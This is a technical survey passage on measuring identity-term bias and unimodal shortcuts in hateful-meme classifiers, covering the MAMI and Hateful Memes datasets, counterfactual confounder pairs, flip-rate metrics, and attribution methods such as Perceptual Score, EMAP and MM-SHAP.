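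Such a rule can pass a test for unimodal reliance. Suppose a classifier flags a meme only if the text contains "dishwasher" and the picture contains a woman. Its prediction changes if a tester replaces either the woman with an empty kitchen or "dishwasher" with "bicycle". The classifier therefore depends on both modalities, but it flags the stereotyped pairing regardless of what the text and picture mean together. To expose the rule, a tester needs harmless memes that contain both the word and a woman. The "Islamic" rule is easier to detect because its prediction stays the same when the picture changes.

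### Measuring the difference between groups

The simplest measure is the false-positive gap. A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and the gap is the difference in this rate between items that mention a group and items that don't. Dixon and colleagues extend this to many identity terms by adding up the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

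This measure requires a threshold above which the classifier flags an item. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced measures that don't need one. Subgroup AUROC is the AUROC calculated only on items that mention the group. Two other measures compare items that mention the group with items that don't. The following scores for eight memes show why these two are necessary.

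| | Scores of hateful memes | Scores of harmless memes |
|---|---|---|
| Memes that mention the group | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60 |
| Memes that do not | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the classifier flags both harmless memes that mention the group and neither of the other harmless ones, so the false-positive gap is 100 percentage points. But subgroup AUROC is a perfect 1.0, because both hateful memes that mention the group score above both harmless ones that do. The classifier gives all memes that mention the group higher scores but still ranks them correctly among themselves.

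The bias appears when harmless memes that mention the group are compared with hateful memes that do not. The hateful meme scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.65 against 0.60), so this cross-group AUROC is 0.25. The researchers call this measure BPSN, for "background positive, subgroup negative". The reverse measure, BNSP, compares hateful memes that mention the group with harmless memes that do not. It is 1.0 here, and a low value would mean that the classifier scores hateful memes that mention the group too low.

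### What classifiers learned from misogynous memes

The MAMI dataset, released for the SemEval-2022 Task 5 competition, has 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes labelled for misogyny. Its makers collected memes that shame, stereotype or objectify women or call for violence against them. In *Recognizing misogynous memes*, Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues (2023) searched the dataset for words and pictured objects that could mislead a classifier.

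They gave each element e, meaning a word or an object tag, a bias score:

S(e) = average over memes containing e of [P(misogynous | all elements) − P(misogynous | all elements except e)]

The probabilities come from a simple model that counts how often each element occurs in each class and treats the elements as independent. The word "dishwasher" scored 0.342, so including it raised the estimated probability of misogyny by 34 percentage points on average. Among the object tags, "dishwasher" scored 0.361, "broom" 0.345, "woman" 0.165 and "cat" −0.283.

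Some of the strongest cues were unrelated to women. "Imgur" and "motifake" scored above 0.25 because they are the names of websites from which the dataset's makers took only misogynous memes. "Memeshappen" scored −0.303, in the opposite direction. A classifier could learn these names, just as one learned the metal token in the hospital X-rays, and a bias study that checks only a list of group names would miss them.

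Rizzi and colleagues then assembled 140 memes, half of them misogynous, around the elements with the most extreme scores. One harmless meme shows a woman and a dishwasher, with a joke about using the machine the wrong way. The researchers call this set synthetic, although they took some of its memes from the web. They scored classifiers on it by averaging subgroup AUROC, BPSN and BNSP over the selected words and tags.

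| Classifier | AUROC on the MAMI test set | Average AUROC on the synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Text and object tags | 0.786 | 0.657 |
| Text and a generated caption | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| VisualBERT | 0.773 | 0.617 |

VisualBERT had the best AUROC, 0.919, when Rizzi and colleagues tested it on held-out parts of the training set, but it ranked last on the synthetic memes. Testing on a random split of one collection had therefore not revealed its dependence on these cues. For some objects, the bias was worse than average. On memes selected for a kitchen utensil in the picture, the first two classifiers both scored 0.36, which is below chance. These figures are imprecise because the set is small, and only the caption-based classifier differed significantly from the others on the paper's combined measure, the mean of the two columns.

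### Remedies and their cost

Researchers have tried to weaken these cues by changing the training data, the loss or the trained classifier's scores. The table compares performance on an ordinary test and on one built around the cues.

| Remedy | Ordinary test, before and after | Test built around the cues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless texts with identity terms (Dixon and colleagues) | AUROC 0.960 → 0.959 | AUROC 0.952 → 0.960 |
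| Delete identity words (Kennedy and colleagues) | F1 0.679 → 0.634 | Accuracy on news 78% → 90% |
| Weak penalty on identity words (Kennedy and colleagues) | F1 0.679 → 0.695 | Accuracy on news 78% → 83% |
| Strong penalty on identity words (Kennedy and colleagues) | F1 0.679 → 0.667 | Accuracy on news 78% → 90% |
| Choose training settings that reduce bias, caption model (Rizzi and colleagues) | AUROC 0.757 → 0.780 | AUROC 0.762 → 0.793 |

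Dixon and colleagues balanced the data by adding 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing the most affected terms, until each term had about the same share of toxic examples as the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the balance rather than the extra data. The improvement was small, however, and the classifier had already scored 0.952 on this test despite its bias.

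Deleting the identity words removes the cue but also removes information, since some sentences are hateful only because of the group they name. Recall on Gab posts fell from 67% to 60%. Kennedy and colleagues therefore kept the words and added a penalty to the loss:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum covers the identity words in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The importance φ(w) is how much the hate score changes when the method hides the word w, averaged over many versions of the neighbouring words. The penalty therefore discourages the model from treating the word as hateful in every context, but lets it learn that certain phrases containing the word are hateful. With the strong penalty, the model did as well on news as after deletion and lost less F1 on the Gab posts.

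Masking is a milder form of deletion. Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini, in *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, replaced cue words in the MAMI training memes with a placeholder and set the probabilities of cue objects to zero. With masking, the AUROC of a group of simple classifiers that voted together rose from 0.799 to 0.819 on a synthetic test set but fell from 0.779 to 0.765 on the ordinary one. Because the method masks "dishwasher" only in misogynous training memes, the word remains only in harmless ones, and a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign that a meme is harmless.

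Balducci and colleagues also tried correcting the scores after training. If a meme contained a cue for misogyny, they multiplied its misogyny score by a number below 1. This produced 0.815 on the synthetic set and 0.773 on the ordinary set. But the correction also lowers the scores of misogynous memes that contain the cue, and it slightly worsened the synthetic result when the classifiers used only the pictures.

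Rizzi and colleagues improved both results by searching for training settings, such as the learning rate and network size, that did well on both sets. The gain was statistically significant for the caption-based model but not for the one with object tags, and VisualBERT's results did not change. The average also doesn't show how much the change varied by cue. The caption-based model's score rose from 0.51 to 0.76 for pictures of dishwashers but fell from 0.63 to 0.55 for cats.

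All these methods require a list of cues in advance. A list of group names would not include "dishwasher", and a list of single words and objects would miss cues that depend on two of them occurring together. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) avoid the need for a list by balancing whole pictures, using AI models to produce 2,479 harmless memes with neutral captions and pictures similar to those in hateful memes. They argue that describing the pictures in words would not be enough, because a classifier can also link "Muslim" or "Black" in a description to hate.

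Reducing one kind of error can increase another. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained text classifiers on extra sentences with swapped group terms. The classifiers' scores then varied less between groups on harmless text but more on toxic text.

### Group bias in vision-language models

A vision-language model that has never trained on a meme dataset can't have learned that dataset's counts, but it can still give too much weight to a group's name. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a neutral meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified as hateful. Their explanations mentioned derogatory language that was not in the meme, and the paper attributes the error to the word "Jewish". Like the VisualBERT examples, this single case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

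Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, made a more systematic test possible by creating 500 base memes in ten versions each, changing only the group, for a total of 5,000. The groups include Muslims, Jews, women, men and immigrants. GPT-5-mini had a macro-F1 of 73.6 (out of 100) on Hateful Memes but only 50.2 on the new memes, and GPT-4.1-mini fell from 70.0 to 52.4. Labeling every new meme hateful would score 40, because two thirds of them are hateful.

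Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the fall to shortcuts such as biases about the target groups, but their results only partly support this. If group bias were the main cause, scores should differ widely between the ten versions. They plotted scores by group for one model, Qwen3-VL, and with 32 examples in the prompt it scored roughly between 40 and 50 on all ten. Much of the fall probably comes from the memes' unfamiliar forms, such as altered spelling, irony and hate disguised as mathematics.

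Their analysis of false positives gives better evidence of identity cues. The largest cluster was harmless memes with unusual lettering. The models misread the friendly words but still recognised the group's name, and flagged the memes. They also flagged counterspeech, such as memes mocking people who hate a group, because it combined the group's name with words like "hate". Qwen3-VL, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini all made both errors.

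Bhaskar and colleagues then used 500 of the memes to learn small adjustments to Qwen3-VL's internal activations. Every base meme appears once for each group in these examples, so the group's name doesn't predict the label. Macro-F1 rose from 46.0 to 72.8 on the remaining memes and did not fall on Hateful Memes. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights on the same 500 memes reached only 46.6, so the balanced data alone can't explain the gain. The adjusted model still flagged some counterspeech as hateful.

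The FBHM results by group use macro-F1, which combines false positives and missed hate in one score. Studies of text separate the two errors better. Hartmann and colleagues replaced minority terms with majority ones in harmless text and found that commercial moderation services gave most minority terms higher hate scores than their majority counterparts. The difference was largest for LGBTQIA+ terms, while Latinx terms often scored lower than their white counterparts.

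In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) examined how much of such a difference comes from the test itself. They gave four recent language models 421 sentence templates, each filled in for the same seven groups. They calculated each group's excess error, which is the model's error rate for that group minus its average rate for the other six on identical templates. On the full test, which also has sentences written for only some groups, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Most of the original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups.

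Differences in missed hate did not disappear in the same way. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In these cases, the models' outputs often described the statement as personal dislike, although the models labeled the same sentence about another group an attack on that group. A model can therefore give an identity cue too little weight as well as too much. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless items) did not reveal the problem, since it was above 95% for all four models.

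Wang and Song added to the prompt a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's explanations included a statement that immigrants were not on the list.

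## How do controlled sample sets expose a shortcut?

Wang and Song changed only the group's name in their templates, so they could separate the name's effect from other differences between sentences. Tests for unimodal shortcuts apply the same principle to memes. Test makers create a counterfactual pair by changing either the text or the image of a meme so that the correct label flips, while keeping the other the same. A model that uses only the unchanged modality receives the same input for both memes, so it gives them the same label and gets one wrong.

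### Construction of the Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed duplicates and images that were not memes, which left 162,000. Annotators from an outside company, trained for four hours in the definition of hate speech, then worked in four phases.

In the first phase, they removed memes that were not in English or that contained material such as nudity or calls to violence. They also removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture. This left about 46,000 memes. For each one, they searched the Getty Images stock library for a picture that would preserve the meme's meaning, and discarded the meme if they found none.

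In the second phase, they rebuilt each meme by placing its text over the stock picture. The new pictures had a licence that allowed researchers to share them. Using one tool and one picture library also removed some accidental cues, such as website names, which predicted misogyny in the MAMI dataset.

In the third phase, other annotators rated each new meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or uncertain. The paper gives the number of ratings per meme as three in one place and five in another. Experts settled serious disagreements, so each meme ended up with a single label.

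In the fourth phase, annotators created the benign confounders. For each hateful meme, they looked for the smallest replacement of the image or text that would make it harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses gives an image confounder, and replacing the sentence with "skunks have a very particular smell" gives a text confounder.

This search also showed whether the picture or the text was hateful by itself. If no new text could make a meme harmless, the picture was hateful. If no new picture could, the text was probably hateful, although the annotators may have failed to find a suitable picture. Kiela and colleagues call a meme multimodal hate if the annotators found both kinds of confounder, and unimodal hate if the picture or the text was already hateful by itself. Almost all the unimodal hate was in the text. The whole process took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme.

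Image confounders weaken word cues because they repeat the words of a hateful meme under the opposite label. For example, "dishwasher" was among the ten most common words in both multimodal hate and image confounders. "Muslims" was in the top ten only for unimodal hate. A sentence that is hateful with any picture can't have an image confounder, so image confounders don't offset that cue.

Das, Wahi and Li (2020) noticed in *Detecting Hate Speech in multi-modal Memes* that most text confounders describe the picture. A model could therefore learn to label a meme harmless whenever its text matches its picture, which requires both modalities but no understanding of hate. A reviewer of Kiela and colleagues' paper raised a related concern that a repeated picture or text might itself reveal the label.

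The names of the confounders can also cause confusion. In *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020) reverse Kiela and colleagues' naming, so their "text confounders" have the same text and different pictures. They report that their classifier did well on image confounders but struggled on text confounders, and infer that it relied too much on text. A reader who assumed Kiela and colleagues' naming would infer instead that it relied on pictures.

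### Why the ceiling for text alone is 80%

The test set is 10% of the finished dataset. Half the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A text-only model can score above 50% because the confounders affect only part of the set.

The table shows how two text-only models would perform. The first gives the best possible answer for every text. The second flags a meme only if its text is hateful by itself. The table is based on the assumptions that each image confounder has its own hateful partner in the test set, that no other texts repeat, and that all unimodal hate is in the text.

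| Memes | Share of the test set | Right with the best answer for every text | Right when flagging only hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image confounders and their hateful partners | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Other multimodal hate | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Unimodal hate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Text confounders | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Random harmless memes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The first model misclassifies only one meme in each pair with the same text, so it reaches 80% accuracy. If some partners are outside the test set, its maximum accuracy is higher. By the same reasoning, an image-only model can reach at most 80%, because text confounders are as common as image confounders.

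Real text-only classifiers score below the text-only ceiling because they don't give the best answer for every text. Kiela and colleagues' text-only baseline reached 62.8%. But even trained annotators reached only 84.7%, less than five points above the ceiling. An accuracy of 75% would be below the ceiling, so it wouldn't prove that a model used the pictures. Getting both memes in a same-text pair right would prove it, because a text-only model can't do that.

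Lippe and colleagues count only 1,300 multimodal hate memes among the 8,500 in the training set. A rule that flags only text that is hateful by itself would be right on the other 7,200, or 85% of the training set, but on only 60% of the test set. A classifier can therefore learn a rule in training that works far less well on the test set.

Kiela and colleagues also ran a competition on the dataset at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, and ranked the entries on a second test set. Lippe and colleagues count 729 multimodal hateful memes, 597 ordinary confounders and 674 adversarial confounders in this second set. The organisers chose the adversarial confounders because VisualBERT had misclassified them. The set contains no unimodal hate, so a rule that flags openly hateful text would flag almost nothing.

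Choosing memes this way makes a test harder, but it also bases the test on one model's mistakes. A classifier built like VisualBERT will probably make some of the same mistakes, while a very different classifier may avoid them without being better at combining text and image. A third of the competition's final test set had this bias.

### Flip rate and correct flip rate

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, define two measures for counterfactual pairs:

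flip rate = pairs on which the two predictions differ / all pairs

correct flip rate = pairs on which both predictions are right / all pairs

The two memes in a pair have opposite labels, so if the model's predictions differ, they are either both right or both wrong. The flip rate minus the correct flip rate is therefore the share of pairs in which the model gets both memes wrong. The next table shows what some simple models would score on pairs with the same text but different pictures.

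| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Correct flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the text | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each meme | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Gets every pair backwards | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Uses only the picture, and has learned which pictures go with hate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two models have the same accuracy, but their flip rates show that one of them never responds to the picture. The last model gets a perfect score without using the text, so a high score on same-text pairs shows only that a model uses the picture. To check whether it also uses the text, a tester needs pairs with the same picture and different texts.

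Accuracy on the pairs limits the correct flip rate but doesn't determine it. Let c be the share of pairs with both predictions right, w the share with both wrong, and s the share with one right. The accuracy on individual memes is then

a = c + s/2

Because c + w + s = 1, this gives c = 2a − 1 + w. Neither w nor s can be negative, so

max(0, 2a − 1) ≤ c ≤ a

A model with 75% accuracy can have a correct flip rate from 50% to 75%. The rate is 50% if the model gets both memes right in half the pairs and gives the same answer to both memes in each pair of the other half. It is 75% if the model gets both memes right in three quarters of the pairs and both wrong in the rest. With 50% accuracy, the range is 0% to 50%.

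Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, and tested it on same-text pairs from the Hateful Memes test set. In one such pair in the dataset, a joke about a truck that comes with a dishwasher refers to an appliance over one picture and insults women over the other. The flip rate was 18.5% and the correct flip rate was 16.3%. By the formulas above, the model gave both memes the same label in 81.5% of pairs and reversed both labels in 2.2%, so its accuracy was about 57%.

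After a second stage of training, the flip rate rose to 30.9% and the correct flip rate to 20.6%. The model responded to the pictures more often, but the share of pairs it got backwards also rose, from 2.2% to 10.3%. By the same arithmetic, its accuracy on the pairs fell to about 55%. The correct flip rate alone would have shown only an improvement.

To test the other direction, Saha and colleagues built MuPHI, a benchmark of 1,630 memes in which both memes in a counterfactual pair use the same picture. For the harmful versions, they generated pictures from descriptions and added captions, choosing combinations in which the picture and caption are each harmless alone. For the harmless versions, a language model suggested positive phrases that suited the picture, and people checked them. MuPHI covers fraud, physical harm and pornography as well as hate speech.

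Recognising the harm in MuPHI's memes takes only the picture and text, not knowledge of old television shows or other popular culture, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from missing facts than in Hateful Memes. But the text changes in every pair, so a text-only model could do well if it learned to recognise the positive phrases. MuPHI's pairs and the same-text pairs from Hateful Memes each test for a shortcut that the other set doesn't.

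### Three memes or four

No model that uses only one modality can correctly classify all three of a hateful meme, its image confounder and its text confounder, but an additive model can, as the skunk example showed. It could fit the three memes even if their labels were different.

The original meme has text A over picture X. One variant puts A over a new picture, Y, and the other puts a new text, B, over X. The model can give A a score of 0 and X whatever score makes it classify A over X correctly. It can then give Y a score that works for A over Y, and B a score that works for B over X. This is possible because each meme after the first adds a text or picture whose score is not yet fixed.

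The fourth combination, B over Y, leaves nothing free, because its score follows from the other three:

f(B, Y) = f(A, Y) + f(B, X) − f(A, X)

Suppose a positive total means hateful, and the model gives the hateful meme +1 and each confounder −1. The fourth meme then gets −3, so the model labels it harmless. This is correct for the skunk example, because a remark about how skunks smell is harmless over a picture of roses. The four labels follow a logical AND, because the meme is an insult only if it has both the compliment and the skunk.

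The additive model fails if the fourth meme is also hateful. Changing only the text or only the picture then flips the label, while changing both leaves it the same. This pattern is called exclusive-or (XOR), and the crossed set of tumbleweed and crowd memes has it. Hessel and Lee counted 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, one from each modality. Additive models can fit 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite, XNOR, which is true when the inputs agree.

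| Test | Best accuracy from text alone | Best accuracy from image alone | Best accuracy of an additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful meme and image confounder | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Hateful meme and text confounder | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Hateful meme and both confounders | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Four memes in an XOR pattern | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Even in an XOR set, a tester has to score the four memes together. The set contains four counterfactual pairs, two that share the same text and two that share the same picture. An additive model that classifies three memes correctly gets both memes right in two of those pairs, so its correct flip rate is 50%. It fails only when the test requires all four answers to be correct.

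The method used to build Hateful Memes is unlikely to produce XOR sets. Annotators looked separately for a replacement text and a replacement picture that would make a meme harmless, and had no reason to choose two that would be hateful together. Searching for XOR sets deliberately would be harder, because each set needs two texts and two pictures that are hateful in two of their four combinations and harmless in the other two.

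These limits concern what an additive model could do on a few memes, and a large dataset is harder to fit. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical rules with three yes-or-no features in each modality, and additive models could fit none of them perfectly. An additive model might therefore fail on a dataset in which the same features recur in many combinations, even if it could correctly classify each hateful meme and its confounders separately. Training also may not find the scores that would work. Kiela and colleagues' late-fusion baseline, an additive model, was barely more accurate than text alone.

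### Paired tests before and after Hateful Memes

The idea of testing a model on nearly identical items came from research on text. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, one sentence says that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and a second version replaces "feared" with "advocated", which changes who "they" are. Kiela and colleagues connect their confounders to two later works. Gardner and colleagues' *Evaluating NLP Models via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes that dataset makers slightly alter test items, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) has people edit a text just enough to flip its label, and the edited texts can also serve as training data.

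Visual question answering had paired tests even earlier. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), people rearranged clipart scenes until the answer to a yes-or-no question changed. They could alter a single object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. This reduced the share of test items with no opposite-answer partner from about 93% to about 20%.

Goyal and colleagues extended the method to photographs for the VQA v2 dataset. They could not edit the photographs, so they showed workers a question, its answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original. The workers chose a picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found no such picture for 22% of questions, sometimes because exceptions are rare, as with bananas, which are almost always yellow. Ten other people then answered the question for each new picture, and in about 9% of cases their most common answer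 matched the original answer.

The question-only model scored 48% on the original dataset and 41% on the balanced one. The drop is modest partly because some photographs have no partner, and probably also because balancing can help a model that guesses the common answer. If the original photograph had an unusual answer, its partner may well have had the common one.

VQA v2 pairs keep the question and change the picture, as image confounders do, so a single pair cannot show that a model combines question and picture interactively. The dataset as a whole comes closer to showing this. When Hessel and Lee replaced the predictions of LXMERT, a pretrained image-text model, with their best additive approximation, accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. Many questions apply to many pictures, and a photograph can't favour "yes" or "no" without a question.

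*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds the four-way crossing into each item. An item has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". The model scores how well each caption fits each picture, which gives four scores per item and 1,600 for the 400 items. The correct answers form an XOR-type pattern, because swapping the caption or the picture alone turns a match into a mismatch, and swapping both restores the match.

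Thrush and colleagues calculate three results from these scores. An item counts towards the text score only if the model rates the right caption higher for both pictures, and towards the image score only if the model rates the right picture higher for both captions. It counts towards the group score only if all four comparisons are right. Random scores would pass 25% of items on the text score, 25% on the image score and 17% on the group score.

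An additive model fails every Winoground item on all three measures. It prefers the same caption for both pictures, so it gets one of them wrong. It also prefers the same picture for both captions, so it fails the image score for the same reason. Winoground therefore tests for interaction more strictly than a hateful meme with two confounders does, although matching captions to pictures requires no judgment about hate.

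None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested on Winoground in 2022, including VisualBERT, did much better than chance. But wrong answers can also have other causes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. It also notes that Winoground is hard to apply to models that generate text, because they don't directly produce a score for how well a caption fits a picture.

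## How can reliance on text or image be measured?

Counterfactual pairs take a long time to make, and most meme datasets contain few or none. Other methods work on ordinary test sets, but they give weaker evidence than a well-built pair, and the simplest of them measures the dataset rather than the classifier.

### Unimodal baselines

A unimodal baseline is a model trained and tested on one modality only. Its score gives a minimum for how well that modality alone can predict the labels. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) gives an example from SocialIQ, a dataset in which a model is given a video, a question and a proposed answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. The dataset's own baseline system reached 64.8% accuracy with all three inputs, while a classifier given only the proposed answer reached 68.7%. A ready-made sentiment program with no training on the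 dataset reached 66.7%, because correct answers tended to sound positive and wrong ones negative.

The answer-only result shows that a model can use a shortcut on SocialIQ, but not that a model trained on all three inputs does. Suppose text alone predicts 70% of the labels in a set of memes, and images alone also predict 70%. A classifier that receives both and scores 70% could be relying on either one.

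A low score from a text-only model doesn't rule out a text shortcut, since a stronger model might find a pattern that the tested one missed. Hessel and Lee therefore recommend using the strongest unimodal models available.

A true image-only baseline for memes needs the picture without its caption, because the text is usually part of the picture. *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, a 2025 paper, tested CLIP, a pretrained pair of text and image encoders, on three meme datasets. The image-only version did better than the text-only version on all three, in one case with an AUROC of 79.6% against 63.0%. The paper says this is probably because CLIP can read the words in the picture.

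### Blanking or swapping one modality

A tester can remove one input from a trained classifier and measure how far its accuracy falls. The easiest way to remove the pictures is to replace them with blank ones, but a classifier trained without blank pictures may respond to them unpredictably. If accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, the classifier may have relied on the pictures, or the blanks may have pushed most of its scores above the classification threshold. For this reason, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, swap inputs between test items instead of using blanks. Each picture and text is then normal, although the pairing is wrong.

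Gat and colleagues' Perceptual Score also uses swaps. It keeps an item's text, gives it the picture from a randomly chosen item, and repeats this with several random pictures:

P(image) = accuracy with the right pictures − average accuracy with random pictures

To calculate the score for text, Gat and colleagues swap the texts instead. They then divide the drop in accuracy by one of two numbers. To compare tasks, they use the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. To compare models on the same task, they use the model's original accuracy. If a meme classifier's accuracy falls from 70% to 52% on a balanced test set, the raw score is 18 points, the task-normalised score is 36% and the model-normalised score is 26%.

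On VQA v2, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 36.5% with random photographs and to 27.4% with random questions. CSS, a method that adds training examples with masked objects or words, was the most accurate of the three models tested on questions that Agrawal and colleagues had re-sorted to defeat guessing. Yet the photographs contributed almost nothing to its accuracy on yes-or-no questions, which was 83.1% with the right photographs and 82.5% with random ones.

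Gat and colleagues suspected that CSS had gained from changing how often each answer occurred in training. They made the same change to an older model's training answers but left the images and questions unaltered. The older model's overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to the 57.9% for CSS. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from answer frequencies.

A large fall in accuracy after a swap shows that the model depends on the swapped input, but not that it combines text and image. An additive model can correctly classify the four skunk and rose memes from the previous section, and it loses 25 points when a tester swaps either the pictures or the texts. A model that interprets the sentence in light of the picture would lose just as much if it gave the same answers.

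A small fall in accuracy can also mislead. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that some random pictures come from items with the same label and some from items with a different label, and their effects on accuracy can cancel. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of memes, and this rises to 78% with pictures from the same class and falls to 62% with pictures from the other class. If both kinds of swap are equally common, the average is still 70% and the Perceptual Score is zero, even though the classifier responds to pictures.

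A related problem is that a model may rely on a picture but misread it, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) note in *MM-SHAP*. If it answers wrongly with both the right picture and a random one, its accuracy doesn't change, so the picture is scored as unused. This matters for hateful memes because classifiers get many of them wrong.

Madaan and colleagues add a condition in which both inputs are random, to measure what a model scores when neither is informative. This score may differ from theoretical chance. They applied the test to three vision-language models, combined by majority vote, on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. The models needed the right image and the right question together on only four benchmarks. Another model might use a shortcut that these three missed, so the result depends on the models as well as the benchmarks.

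### EMAP: the closest additive model

Hessel and Lee call their closest additive approximation EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), and it tests for the interaction that swapping can't detect. For a trained model f, the replacement scores are:

f̂(t, v) = average of f(t, ·) over all pictures + average of f(·, v) over all texts − average of f over all pairs

The first term is the model's average hatefulness score for a text across all the images, and the second is its average score for an image across all the texts. Both include the model's overall average score, so the formula subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee proved that the resulting scores have the smallest total squared difference from the original scores, over all text-image pairs, of any additive scores. If accuracy falls when they replace the original scores, the model was using interactions between text and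 image to get answers right.

The table applies the formula to two classifiers that score a meme 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful. Both classifiers score the four memes made by pairing text A or B with picture X or Y. The AND classifier flags only A over X, as in the skunk example. The XOR classifier flags A over X and B over Y, as in the crossed tumbleweed and crowd memes.

| Meme | AND score | Closest additive score | XOR score | Closest additive score |
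|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over X | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A over Y | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B over X | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B over Y | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The AND classifier's output averages 0.5 for text A, 0.5 for picture X and 0.25 over all four memes, so the additive score for A over X is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the additive version still classifies all four memes correctly. The XOR classifier averages 0.5 for every text and every picture, so its additive version gives all four memes the same score and gets only half of them right.

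The AND classifier contains an interaction, since its scores changed, but none of its answers depended on that interaction. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model is additive. A fall in accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because EMAP minimises squared error, not the number of mistakes. On an XOR set, EMAP gets two of the four memes right, while the best additive model gets three.

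Hessel and Lee first checked the method on artificial data in which only the combination of two inputs predicted the label. Two interactive models scored about 99%, while their additive versions scored 49% and 54%, close to chance. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs that its makers balanced to make guessing less effective, LXMERT's score fell from 60.3% to 41.0% when it was made additive.

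By contrast, on six of the seven tasks built from social media posts, the additive version of the best interactive model scored within 0.4 points of the original, and on one of those six it did slightly better. The exception was a task about whether a tweet's picture adds meaning to its text, where the score fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

One of the six, a Twitter sentiment task, shows why comparing models isn't enough. An interactive model reached 80.9% accuracy and a simple additive one 76.1%, but the interactive model's own additive version scored 80.7%. Nearly all of the almost five-point gain therefore came from using each modality better separately, rather than from combining text and image.

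These tasks are not hate detection, and Hessel and Lee stress that EMAP describes one model on one dataset. EMAP also doesn't show which modality an additive model uses, since a text-only classifier also loses no accuracy under it. A tester can find out which modality the model uses by swapping the images and checking whether its predictions change.

EMAP also has practical drawbacks. A test set of 500 memes requires scores for 250,000 text-image pairs, most of them combinations that nobody would post. If a classifier behaves strangely on those pairs, that will affect the averages. EMAP also needs a numerical score for each pair, so a model that outputs only "hateful" or "not hateful" provides little information.

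### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a meme classifier, the players are parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that part appears, over every possible order of revealing the parts. For part j of n,

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)]

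where S runs over all sets of parts that don't include j, and f(S) is the output when the model sees only the parts in S. The values add up to the difference between the output for the whole meme and the output with everything masked.

MM-SHAP calculates a value for every text token and every image patch. It then adds up their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, to get the text's share:

T-SHAP = Σ_text |φ_j| / (Σ_text |φ_j| + Σ_image |φ_j|)

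The text's share is calculated from the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. Suppose one word in a meme contributes +0.3, another contributes −0.3 and the picture contributes +0.2. The text's share is 0.6 out of 0.8, or 75%. If the signs were kept, the two words would cancel and the text would appear to contribute nothing.

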